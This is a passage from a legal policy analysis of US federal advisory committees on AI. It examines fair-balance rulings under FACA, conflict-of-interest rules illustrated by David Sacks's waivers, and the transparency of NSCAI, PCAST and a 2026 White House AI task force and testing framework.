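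A clear standard for judging whether a committee is unbalanced is hard to find. In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* (1989), the consumer group Public Citizen complained that a food-safety committee included people from the food industry but no consumer advocates. The D.C. Circuit's three judges each wrote an opinion. Judge Laurence Silberman thought courts could not review a committee's balance, because the relevant points of view are "virtually infinite" and choosing among them is a political decision. Judge Daniel Friedman thought courts could review it, but found the membership fair enough for a technical committee. Judge Harry Edwards agreed that courts could review it and would have ruled for Public Citizen. The group lost, although two of the three judges thought courts could review the question.

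The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with Silberman in a trade case. Public health groups wanted a seat on each of six industry committees that advise American trade negotiators, including one for information technology and electronic commerce. The US Trade Representative never answered their requests. Smith (2008), in *Cpath v. Office of US Trade*, wrote for the court that neither FACA nor the trade statute gave it a meaningful standard to apply. The trade statute required officials to represent all industry, labour, agricultural or service interests "insofar as is practicable", but the judges could not tell when adding a public health member would be practicable. They dismissed the case without deciding whether the committees were balanced.

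Smith called the holding narrow and left open whether courts could review balance under other statutes. That was necessary because other appeals courts had already reviewed it. In 1999, in a case about a federal institute for workplace health, the Fifth Circuit held that courts could review both halves of the requirement. In 2004 the Tenth Circuit did the same for councils that advise on public land, where detailed regulations specified which interests should have seats. Smith found the Tenth Circuit's decision persuasive only because of those regulations. By this reasoning, the statute behind the National AI Advisory Committee, which lists the kinds of organisation members should come from, gives a court a more specific standard to apply than a presidential order asking for diverse perspectives.

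Even a court that is willing to review balance may find an all-business panel lawful. In the 1983 case, business executives ran President Reagan's survey of wasteful government spending, and anti-hunger groups wanted seats because they feared it would recommend cuts to food programmes. The trial judge found from Reagan's order that the survey's purpose was to apply private-sector management expertise to federal programmes. Given that purpose, the judge concluded, the groups had not shown any imbalance that a court could correct. The D.C. Circuit called this conclusion "unimpeachable".

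A broad mandate led to a different result in 2020. Attorney General William Barr had appointed a commission on law enforcement whose 18 members were all current or former law enforcement officials. Its mandate also covered social problems such as addiction, homelessness and mental illness. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation, sued, and Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the commission was not fairly balanced. He reasoned that Congress had passed FACA to limit officials' discretion, so it was unlikely to have left balance entirely up to them. Bates stopped the commission's work until it complied. The Justice Department eventually published the commission's report with a court-ordered notice that the commission had violated FACA.

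Bates's view of the courts' role is more convincing than Silberman's. Silberman was right that no legal principle determines whether consumers deserve two seats or five, but a judge does not need one to see that a commission on the whole criminal justice system has no members from outside law enforcement. If courts cannot correct even that, appointing officials can interpret the balance requirement however they like.

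### The vaccine committee

The most detailed recent ruling on balance concerns the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members and announced the first replacements two days later. The American Academy of Pediatrics and others sued. The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2026, and in March the district judge found that the new committee probably violated FACA (Murphy 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*).

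Murphy started with the committee's function and took the standard from the government's own documents. The charter called for people with knowledge of immunisation, experience in using vaccines, or expertise in vaccine research or safety. By his count, at most six of the 15 members had any meaningful experience with vaccines. That count included two members appointed after the motion was filed, whose qualifications he had assumed. The government replied that every member had an advanced degree and that their backgrounds varied widely. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields, but the committee's job was to advise on vaccines.

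This finding about functions also decided the question of viewpoints because, in Murphy's opinion, members without expertise in vaccines could not represent the range of views among vaccine experts. He therefore did not have to say how many sceptics or supporters of vaccination a fair committee would have, the kind of judgement Silberman thought courts should avoid.

Murphy also concluded that the government had probably acted arbitrarily in how Kennedy chose the members, because it gave no reason for departing from its own procedures. The committee still had a balance plan from 2024. Under it, the department used to solicit candidates widely, collect their CVs and ethics forms, and have a steering committee review them, which took about two years. The new appointments took less than four months, even on the most generous reading of the evidence. Murphy did not decide whether Kennedy had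 exerted inappropriate influence.

As a remedy, the doctors' groups wanted the court to bar the committee from meeting, while the government wanted the court to suspend only as many members as necessary to restore the balance. Murphy thought the government's proposal would make him choose the committee by veto, and that the whole appointment process was tainted anyway. He suspended the appointments of all 13 members the plaintiffs had challenged, along with every vote the new committee had taken. The department remained free to appoint a lawful committee.

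The government appealed to the First Circuit in Boston. In their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) complained that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". At the October 6 hearing, the government's lawyer said the committee could not meet because the court might block any new members too (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reported that one judge could not tell what authority the order was based on. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

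The First Circuit could reverse Murphy without addressing balance. In *Defendants Reply re Motion for Stay* (2026), the government raised the possibility that the plaintiffs lack standing or that appointing committee members is not a final agency action. If the court accepts the second argument, challenging any federal committee's membership in its region will be very difficult, however clear the standard. But in 2020 the First Circuit allowed a challenge to an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) policy that barred scientists with EPA grants from serving on the agency's committees, and wrote that FACA requires agencies to keep a fair balance.

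One weakness of Murphy's method is that an agency can rewrite its charter. Kennedy filed a renewed charter on April 1, 2026, two weeks after the ruling. Children's Health Defense, a vaccine-critical group that Kennedy used to lead, argued in its *Movants' Motion for Stay of Preliminary Injunction Pending Appeal* (2026) that the new version expanded the categories of expertise and so changed the circumstances of the case. A judge could answer that the committee's function is still to advise on vaccines, regardless of how the charter describes its members. But each time an agency loosens its own requirements, a challenger has less written evidence to use.

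### Applying the rulings to an AI council

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce appoints a 13-member AI council with 12 executives and investors and one university researcher, the same proportions as on PCAST. A union federation and a consumer group sue. The outcome would depend on which court's reasoning applied and on whether the Secretary asked for advice on AI policy in general or on one business problem. The table gives the likely outcomes.

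| How the court treats balance | Broad mandate: AI's effects on jobs, safety and competition | Narrow mandate: how companies can build data centres faster |
|---|---|---|
| There is no standard to apply (trade committees, 2008) | Challengers lose | Challengers lose |
| Members must suit the mandate (spending survey, 1983) | Challengers have a good case | Challengers lose |
| A broad mandate needs outside views (law enforcement commission, 2020) | Challengers probably win | Challengers probably lose |
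| Members must match the agency's own documents (vaccine committee, 2026) | Depends on the charter | Challengers probably lose |

The challengers' best argument is that the council will advise on jobs and consumer safety although none of its members speaks for workers or consumers. They should not rest their case on business people holding 12 of the 13 seats, because none of these courts set a quota, and Murphy wrote that he had not used a mathematical formula. The Secretary might reply that the researcher can speak for the public, much as Friedman thought a food-safety committee could do without consumer advocates. That reply is weak because the researcher is one professor among 12 business people, and it is weaker still if the professor studies computer chips.

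The argument that succeeded against the vaccine committee would be weaker here, because a charter that asks for "experience in developing or deploying AI" would cover most people who run AI companies. The challengers would have a stronger case if the charter also asked for expertise in labour economics or biosecurity and no member had any. They could add that the Secretary had called a few acquaintances instead of looking widely for candidates, though Murphy treated a poor search as evidence of imbalance but not as sufficient proof.

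Under FACA, an objection to the members' investments falls under the ban on inappropriate influence. Murphy had already found the council unbalanced, so the judge did not need to decide that objection and left it open. If this were the challengers' only claim, they would have to show more than that the members stood to profit, because FACA allows people with a stake in the outcome to serve.

A narrow mandate removes most of these arguments. If the Secretary wants to know how to build data centres faster, builders and financiers are suitable advisers, and the union's complaint resembles that of the anti-hunger groups in 1983. People who live near the sites or pay higher electricity bills have a stronger claim to be affected than the union, but they would still have to explain why a panel on construction needs them. The Secretary both writes the mandate and picks the members, so an official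 who wants an industry panel can usually define a job for which industry members are the obvious choice. The council should then keep to that job. If it went on to recommend limits on AI companies' legal liability, challengers could argue that its membership had not been balanced for that function.

The case would be harder if the President had appointed the council. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the challengers would have to sue someone else, such as the department supporting the council. They would also struggle to get a quick court order. Insurers must cover the vaccines that the immunisation committee recommends, which helped the doctors' groups show that its next votes would harm them. But an AI council's report has no legal effect until someone acts on it, and the council could finish the report and disband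 before a court ruled.

Winning a lawsuit might not change much either. A court that found the council unbalanced would probably leave the new appointments to the Secretary, who could add a union economist and a consumer lawyer. The council would have a better claim to balance, but executives and investors would still hold 12 of its 15 seats.

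## How conflict-of-interest rules treat outside advisers

A fairly balanced committee can still include people who stand to profit from its advice. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to members individually, and how strict its requirements are depends mainly on whether the government appoints them as special government employees or as representative members.

### Two kinds of member

A special government employee is a temporary official, paid or unpaid, who may serve up to 130 days in any 365-day period. Representative members are not government employees, and agencies expect them to favour the group they speak for.

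| | Special government employee | Representative member |
|---|---|---|
| Whose view the member gives | Their own | An outside group's |
| Financial disclosure | To the agency, usually in confidence | None |
| Conflict review by the agency | Yes | No |
| Criminal conflict statute | Applies | Does not apply |
| What the public can request | Any waiver, sometimes with details removed | No financial records exist |

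If the law or order that creates a committee does not specify a member's status, agency officials decide it. According to the Congressional Research Service, under federal guidance they should consider whether the government will pay the member and whether the member will speak for the government. Representative status is reasonable for the head of a chip makers' association, because the other members know whom that person speaks for. It is harder to defend for a well-known investor whom the government presents as an independent expert. But an official could avoid examining the investor's holdings by classifying the investor as a representative of the technology industry.

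Special government employees on committees generally report their finances on Form 450, which goes to the agency's ethics staff and stays confidential. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reforming the Federal Advisory Committee Landscape for Improved Evidence-based Decision Making* says members must fill it in before every meeting even if nothing has changed, which burdens busy experts and agency staff. Senior officials instead file public reports, which anyone can request through a form from the Office of Government Ethics, the agency that interprets the conflict rules. A reporter can therefore look up a cabinet secretary's shares, but usually not those of an executive who advises the secretary.

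The law also places fewer limits on special government employees' outside income. Regular officials may not take a private salary for their government work, but a company can keep paying an executive who serves as a special government employee. Senator Warren's office (2025) argued in a letter that the rules are flexible because these employees should work for the government no more than 130 days a year.

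### What the criminal statute forbids

Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for federal officials, including special government employees, to take part personally and substantially in certain matters that affect their own finances. Giving advice counts as taking part, so the statute can apply to a committee member even when someone else makes the decision.

The first step in applying the statute is to identify the financial interest. This covers possible gains and losses to the member and to the member's spouse, minor children and general partners. It also covers those of any organisation that the member serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee, and of any prospective employer with which the member is negotiating. An adviser who sold every share in an AI start-up could still have a conflict if they remained one of its directors.

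The statute applies only to a "particular matter", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) defines as one focused on specific persons or on a discrete and identifiable class of them. In its examples, a rule for meat-packing companies qualifies, but a safety rule for every employer in the country does not. A broad health care reform bill does not qualify as a whole, but a section of it that limits prescription drug prices does, because that section focuses on drug companies.

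The line between a particular matter and broad policy is harder to draw for a technology that most industries use. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *Identifying Particular Matters of General Applicability*, a group is a class only if there is some reason to treat it as one besides the policy's focus on it, such as its being an industry or a profession. A policy aimed at an industry can be a particular matter even if it also affects other people or serves a broad public purpose. By this test, a licensing scheme for frontier developers is a particular matter even if its purpose is to protect everyone, while a general plan to prepare workers for AI probably is not.

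The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the financial interest. An effect is direct if a close causal link connects the government's action to the gain or loss, which excludes gains that arise only because the whole economy grows. It is predictable if the possibility of it is real rather than speculative. The size of the gain or loss does not matter at this stage.

A member who meets all these conditions must recuse, unless an exemption or a waiver applies. Selling the asset also ends the conflict. Members are responsible for noticing their own conflicts, and they recuse by not taking part. They should tell whoever assigned the work, but most need not put anything in writing. The public may never learn that an AI company's founder left the room for an agenda item, or that a founder who should have left stayed.

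### Small holdings and outside jobs

Some interests are too small or remote to require recusal. In the 2009 edition of the rules, the main exemptions for investments covered:

- shares in a diversified mutual fund, whatever their value
- up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in the companies involved, if the matter concerns specific parties such as the bidders for a contract
- up to $25,000 of publicly traded shares in any one company, and $50,000 in all affected companies, if the matter concerns a whole class

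The limits include shares owned by the member's spouse and minor children. The last two exemptions do not cover a stake of any value in a private company, so they do not help someone who has invested in AI start-ups.

Another exemption, specific to advisory committees, allows a special government employee on a FACA committee to work on a matter that affects a whole class even if the member's outside employer belongs to that class. For example, a chemist whose company is developing an AIDS vaccine may help write standards for AIDS vaccine trials. An employee of a frontier developer could likewise help write standards for testing frontier models. Without this exemption, committees would have trouble using the practical knowledge they appoint company staff for.

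The Department of Health and Human Services' *Exception for Particular Matter of General Applicability* sets out the exemption's limits for the department's own advisers. The exemption covers only real employment, which excludes some consultants, and it does not cover shares in the employer. It applies only if the matter does not affect the member or the employer in any special way.

The last limit matters most in AI, where many companies pay their staff partly in shares and founders hold far more. An engineer who receives only a salary could rely on the exemption, but Mark Zuckerberg could not. The limit on special effects might also exclude some engineers, because very few companies build frontier models. In a similar exemption for academics, the rules treat a university as specially affected by a grant programme if it is one of only two or three likely to receive the money. A safety standard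 that in practice bound only three developers might likewise specially affect each of them.

### Two tests for a waiver

If no exemption applies, the official who appointed the member can still grant a waiver. Under the ordinary test, the official must find that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the member's service. Special government employees on advisory committees can qualify under an easier test, which requires the official to certify that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. Even a very large interest can be waived this way if the need is great enough.

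Under either test, the official must put the waiver in writing before the member acts. When deciding whether a committee needs someone despite a conflict, the official may consider how unusual the person's qualifications are and how hard it would be to find a similar expert without the conflict. The official should consult the Office of Government Ethics where practicable and must send it a copy of the waiver, but does not need its approval. According to the Federation of American Scientists, no public guidance explains which conflicts receive waivers.

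The official may also compare the holding with the member's total wealth, which favours the very rich. A $10 million stake is half the wealth of someone with $20 million but only 1 percent of the wealth of someone with $1 billion. The billionaire may well care less about the stake, but could still make a lot of money from a favourable policy.

### An adviser with $10 million of chip shares

Suppose a special government employee on a federal committee owns $10 million of stock in a publicly traded chip company but does not work there. The committee considers three subjects.

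If an advisory body considers whether the Defense Department should give a company a contract, an adviser who owns shares in that company may have to recuse. The matter involves a specific company, and the contract would increase its revenue, so an adviser whose shares are worth far more than the $15,000 limit must recuse. A waiver would be hard to justify because many people without shares in the company can judge the contract.

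The committee then turns to export rules for AI chips. The Code of Federal Regulations has a very similar example, in which a Commerce Department employee helps to draft an export rule for portable computers. The rule is a particular matter because it affects the companies that sell such computers. The employee owns $37,000 of shares in two of them but may still take part, because neither holding exceeds the $25,000 limit for one company and the total is under $50,000. The adviser's holding is 400 times the limit for one company. The exemption for outside jobs does not apply, because the interest comes from shares. The adviser therefore cannot give this advice without selling shares or obtaining a waiver.

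Finally, the committee considers whether the country should double its spending on research. The money would go to universities, hospitals, farms and many industries, and everyone might eventually benefit. The proposal resembles another example in the rules, the President's Council of Economic Advisers' recommendations about economic growth, which are not a particular matter. Section 208 does not apply, so the adviser can argue for the proposal, draft it and vote for it without selling anything. A representative member could take part in all three discussions.

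The size of the adviser's possible profit has little effect on this result. If the contract would raise the company's share price by 0.1 percent and the research programme would raise it by 2 percent, an adviser with $10 million in shares would have to stay out of the decision that could gain them $10,000 but could advise on the one that could gain them $200,000.

It makes sense for the statute to leave out broad policy, because almost everyone with a job, a pension or a house has a financial interest in economic policy, and a ban would leave the government with hardly anyone to ask. Members' interests should also partly cancel out on broad questions, since what helps one industry may hurt another, unless most members invest in the same industry, as they do on the current President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The exception matters especially for AI councils because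 governments often ask them for national strategies. The same problem arose with Eric Schmidt's investments while he chaired NSCAI.

A broad recommendation can become a particular matter when the committee adds detail. If the committee proposes to reserve $20 billion of the new research money for chip design, the adviser should sit out that part, just as an official with drug shares should sit out the section on drug prices. By then, the adviser may already have helped persuade the committee that chips are the country's most urgent research need.

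### David Sacks's investments and waivers

David Sacks, now PCAST's co-chair, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 and kept working at his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. He had made this a condition of taking the post, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025). The White House made him an unpaid special government employee and gave him two waivers.

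The first waiver, dated March 5, 2025, concerned cryptocurrency. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes it as covering "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". This wording let Sacks advise on rules for the whole industry, but not on a contract or an investigation involving a company he had a stake in.

The date of the second waiver, for AI, is less certain. The New York Times also dates it to March, while *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) dates it to June. Both could be right if the White House signed it in March and released it in June.

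The date matters because a waiver must come before the official acts. In May Sacks negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. If he had no waiver for AI by then, he could lawfully do this only if the deal affected no financial interest that required his recusal. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said none of his holdings benefited from it. The White House said he had recused himself from conflicting matters until he sold the asset or received a waiver.

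Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency investments, including Bitcoin and shares in the exchange Coinbase, and at least $85 million of that belonged to Sacks personally, Fortune (2025) reported. He also sold or was selling stakes in Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. The White House said he had sold, or begun to sell, over 99 percent of his holdings in companies that might create a conflict.

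In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he still held 708 technology investments, directly or through Craft, and that 449 of the companies had ties to AI. The waiver listed only 11 of these as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies. Forty-one of the companies had AI in their names. The White House acknowledged in the waiver that many of the software companies would probably come to use AI in their main business, but said that they did not yet do so in any material way.

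Neither figure measures the conflict well. The New York Times included companies that merely advertised AI services, as many software companies did by 2025, and some of them would gain little from Sacks's policies. The White House's figure is worse, because Sacks was advising on how to spread AI through the economy, and the companies most likely to adopt it next had an obvious interest in that advice. The 99 percent claim also depends on which companies the White House thought could create a conflict.

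The clearest connection between Sacks's advice and one of his investments is in cryptocurrency. He promoted the GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025 to regulate stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency designed to keep a constant price. Craft owned 7.8 percent of BitGo, a company that works with stablecoin issuers. At BitGo's 2023 valuation, that stake would be worth more than $130 million. BitGo advertised its service as suited to the new law, and in September it applied to sell shares to the public.

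Hoffman replied that the act contained no specific benefit for BitGo. This may be true, but section 208 does not require one. A law for one industry can be a particular matter, and a gain that a company shares with its competitors still counts. Sacks's defence therefore depends on his waiver.

### His reply and the ethics office's part

Sacks denied that he had profited from the job. He said on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that "it's actually cost me a lot of money to serve", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). That is plausible, since he would have missed any later rise in the value of the companies he sold, but it does not answer the objection to the investments he kept. The test under Section 208 is whether a matter affects an official's current interests,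 and an official can lose money on the job overall while still profiting from a particular policy. Outsiders cannot calculate whether Sacks gained or lost overall, because his public filings give neither the value of his remaining AI and cryptocurrency stakes nor the dates of his sales.

Kathleen Clark, a specialist in government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that the waivers were shams that lacked rigorous analysis and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". She also criticised the cryptocurrency waiver for stating Sacks's interests as percentages of his total assets rather than in dollars. His stake in Craft's portfolio came to less than 3.8 percent of his assets, which could be almost $38 million if he were worth $1 billion.

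The percentage also doesn't capture all of his interest. Section 208 counts the interests of an organisation that an official serves as a general partner or employee, so Craft's potential gains matter as well as Sacks's share of them. The interests of Glue, a start-up with an AI-assisted chat service, also count because Sacks stayed on its board. Hoffman said that the rules allowed this, and they do allow outside directorships. But a director needs a waiver or an exemption to advise on a particular matter that affects the company.

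Sacks said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's venture investments. Hoffman gave a narrower account, saying the office had determined that Sacks should sell some types of AI investments but not others. Either account may be accurate, but the waivers' validity did not depend on the office's agreement. White House counsel David Warrington issued the cryptocurrency waiver, according to *David Sacks and Craft Ventures Sell $200,000,000 Worth of Crypto-Related Investments* (Dolor, 2025). In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren cites it as a waiver under the ordinary test, which requires the remaining interest to be insubstantial.

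Trump fired the ethics office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the first waiver. The office's support would be more convincing if he had not just done so, though the firing does not show that its advice was wrong. The office does not appear to have published its reasoning.

Public Citizen's *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* called for his resignation. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NPR that he objected less to Sacks's conflicts than to his judgement, because Sacks wanted the technology industry to grow without enough regard for public safety. Conflict-of-interest law does not address that objection. An investor who has spent decades backing technology companies may sincerely believe that what helps them helps the country, and selling all their shares probably wouldn't change that belief.

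### What applies to PCAST's members

The Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) states that Sacks was the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser until March 2026, although Fox Business reported that he kept that post when he became PCAST's co-chair. If he gave up that post, his 2025 waivers may not cover his work on the council. Under the rules, a waiver should describe the employee's role, and the White House wrote his for a different role.

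The White House does not appear to have said whether the council's other members are special government employees or representatives, or to have published a waiver for any of them. They are probably special government employees, because the President appointed them as individuals and the order that created the council calls for expertise and diverse perspectives, not delegates from particular industries. If they are representatives, section 208 does not apply to them.

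If the advisers are special government employees, the statute restricts only some of their work. They can discuss AI's effect on the American workforce without recusing themselves, because that subject concerns almost everyone. But the report on AI risk that the White House requested in October 2026 is partly about who should be accountable for AI models, and a recommendation to make frontier developers liable for harm would focus on a small class of companies. Zuckerberg and Sergey Brin have large holdings in two of them, so they would need waivers to work on that recommendation. Nvidia's Jensen Huang would need one to advise on chip exports.

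It would be hard to grant Huang a waiver under the ordinary test because his financial interest is clearly substantial. The Revolving Door Project put his wealth at $187.1 billion, presumably most of it in Nvidia shares. Under the test for advisory committees, the White House could argue that nobody else knows the chip business as well. But a retired chip executive or an engineering professor might know enough to advise on exports, and the official deciding on the waiver may consider their availability.

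That official would be the White House counsel, whom an executive order authorizes to grant waivers to the President's appointees on boards and committees. The counsel works for the President who chose the members, and only the Justice Department can prosecute members who should have recused themselves. The public can ask for copies of any waivers, although the counsel's office may remove some details. The members' legal status may become clearer in January 2027, when the council's two-year term ends. If Trump extends the council, the new charter should state whether he regards them as special government employees or as representatives.

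## What the public can see of the advice

Advisory committee members usually report their finances confidentially, so outsiders who suspect that a member's interests affected the advice have to look for evidence in the committee's meetings and papers. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) opens many of these to the public. But it covers only committees, and AI companies also advise the government in other ways.

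### What FACA opens

A committee must announce each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least seven days ahead. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the notice must give the time, place and agenda and explain how to send written comments. Anyone may attend or submit a statement, but the public may speak only if the agency's guidelines allow it. The committee must keep detailed minutes that list who attended, describe each matter discussed and include every report the committee received or approved.

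FACA also gives the public access to the committee's papers, including drafts. People do not need to request them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets anyone ask an agency for its records. A FOIA requester has to know what to ask for and may wait months for an answer. Committee papers should be available while the committee is still working, so a union could read a draft and object before the members vote on it.

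An agency can close all or part of a meeting, but its head must give the reasons in writing and cite a ground from the Government in the Sunshine Act, a 1976 law on open meetings. Four of that law's ten grounds matter most for AI:

- classified information about defence or foreign policy
- trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information
- information that another statute requires the government to keep secret
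- information whose early release would significantly frustrate a planned agency action

The committee must keep minutes of closed meetings too, and must report on its activities at least once a year if it holds any.

### Work that stays out of sight

Much of a committee's work can happen outside its open meetings. Members may meet privately to gather facts or do research, as long as they do not deliberate. Subcommittees that report only to the parent committee may deliberate in private, and the rules do not specify how much the parent committee must discuss their advice before adopting it. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) leaves most of its work to subcommittees, so people who attend its full meetings may see only the final stage of deliberation.

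The openness rules also do not apply when officials take advice from people one at a time. If five chief executives each recommend the same export rule to a cabinet secretary by telephone, the public gets neither the notice nor the minutes that it would get if they met as a committee. Some exception is necessary because officials could hardly work if every conversation required a week's notice, but this one lets an official who wants privacy avoid creating a committee.

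Privately funded bodies have no duty to open their meetings either. After NSCAI finished its work, its chair Eric Schmidt, its vice chair and its executive director set up the Special Competitive Studies Project with money from a Schmidt fund. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) calls it a privatised version of the commission. The project can give the government similar advice, but the public sees only what it publishes and what agencies release from their correspondence with it.

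### The lawsuit over NSCAI's records

Congress created NSCAI in August 2018. In February 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, asked the Defense Department for records about the commission, but the department refused to expedite the request. EPIC wrote to the commission in September and sued later that month. EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) argued that the commission had broken both FOIA and FACA.

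The commission's private work included 13 meetings and more than 100 briefings, according to Access Reports (2019), a newsletter on information law. Law & Crime's *Federal Judge Orders National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to Open Meetings* reports EPIC's allegation that the commission had published no notices, agendas, minutes or meeting materials.

The government first argued that FOIA did not apply to the commission because it was not an agency. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument in December 2019 (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*). He noted that the commission's statute says it "shall be considered an independent establishment of the Federal Government", and that FOIA covers establishments in the executive branch. The government had asked him not to read FOIA literally, and he refused (EPIC, 2019). The commission began releasing records on January 28, 2020.

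The government then argued that a body subject to FOIA could not also be subject to FACA. McFadden rejected this argument on June 1 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020). He reasoned that the commission could answer requests for old records while also publishing new ones as it worked. FACA's exception for groups of officials did not apply, because the commissioners were not regular federal employees. McFadden ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available on a rolling basis.

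The commission held its first public meeting on July 20, 2020, by video. By then it had given EPIC thousands of pages, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020). They included presentations by outside groups. In one, a group described American AI policy as a competition with China and argued that the United States was adopting AI too slowly. Another covered combining AI with psychology, for example to analyse video interviews and track behaviour. EPIC also obtained a report on best practices for advisory commissions that the commission had received in early 2019. The report contained no recommendations on transparency or public participation. The commission did not release Schmidt's 38-page financial disclosure.

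These records show some of what the commissioners heard, but much less of how they reached their conclusions. At the first public meeting, they voted unanimously for a set of recommendations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). They may have agreed from the start, but it is at least as likely that they had settled their differences beforehand.

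The openness also came late. The commission held its first public meeting 23 months after the law created it, and published its final report a little over seven months later. It had sent Congress an interim report in November 2019, before any of its meetings were public. EPIC commented on a draft of the final report and urged the commission to recommend binding limits on the use of AI. According to Winters, the commission made no specific recommendations to protect individuals. EPIC and the government settled the case in July 2021, four months after the final report was published.

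### The Super Intelligence Force and the company accord

McFadden's rulings do little to help the public get records from the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created in October 2026. Its four leaders are full-time officials, so FACA's exception applies. Congress did not create the force or call it an independent establishment, and Stan reported that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. The government could therefore argue that the force is not an agency under FOIA, which does not cover the President's immediate staff. People can still send FOIA requests to the agencies that the four leaders run or work for, but they may get only the copies of the force's records that those agencies keep.

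The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started its 120-day timetable. An advisory committee cannot meet until it has filed its charter with Congress and the Library of Congress, but the task force did not have to file its charter. It should report on AI's risks and opportunities within the 120 days, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). FACA does not require the task force to publish this report, or the President to respond to it.

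The force plans to consult companies directly. Scott Kupor, one of its leaders and the director of the government's personnel office, told Curi (2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*) that he would seek views from the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, and that the force would stay in close touch with AI companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that another leader, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, will build a system for AI companies to report security breaches and other incidents.

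Company executives could be heavily involved in a task force of government officials before FACA applied to it. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney led such a task force on energy, and two advocacy groups sued for its records because they believed that energy lobbyists had effectively been members. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2005 that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto over the group's decisions. By that standard, AI executives could attend an AI task force's meetings and comment on its drafts without triggering FACA. The legal risk would be greater if the task force regularly convened the same executives and asked them for joint recommendations, because the executives might then count as an advisory committee themselves.

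An officials-only group can also have ties to industry. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm of PCAST member Marc Andreessen. Because he is a senior official, the public can check his investments but not attend his meetings on AI. The public can probably attend PCAST's meetings but not check its members' investments.

Heads of AI companies had already agreed with Trump on a one-page AI safety accord in September. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. Trump has called it "morally binding", but it contains no penalties or deadlines. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and the force's chair, will run a working group on it with the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. FACA does not apply to the accord, because the companies were making promises and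 not recommending policy. It also does not apply to the working group if all its members are officials, but it probably would if company representatives joined and helped the group recommend what the accord should require.

The force's request for a PCAST report on AI risk is an exception to this privacy. PCAST is an advisory committee, so it must discuss the report in an open meeting unless a ground for closure applies, and the President must tell Congress within a year what he is doing about any recommendations it publishes.

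### The unpublished testing framework

The government has been most secretive about the rules for testing new models before release. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to their most advanced models. The framework also lets selected "trusted partners" use a model before everyone else. The order called for a classified process to decide which models are advanced enough to be covered, but it did not classify the framework.

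Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the White House's AI framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia reviewed the text at the White House, and Fortune (2026) reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. The White House did not plan to publish the text. An official conceded that it was unclassified but told Axios that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

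FACA does not seem to have required anything more. Officials may take comments on a draft from companies separately, or present their plans to a group of companies, without creating an advisory committee. But if the White House had appointed the same companies to an advisory committee and shown it the draft, the public would have had a right to read the draft too, unless a FOIA exemption covered it.

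Without FACA, outsiders had to request records under FOIA. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) argued that speed was essential because developers release new models every few weeks or months, and the government applies the rules to each one. It also noted that the Commerce Department had given Anthropic ninety minutes in June to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models. A company may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review by a government with such powers.

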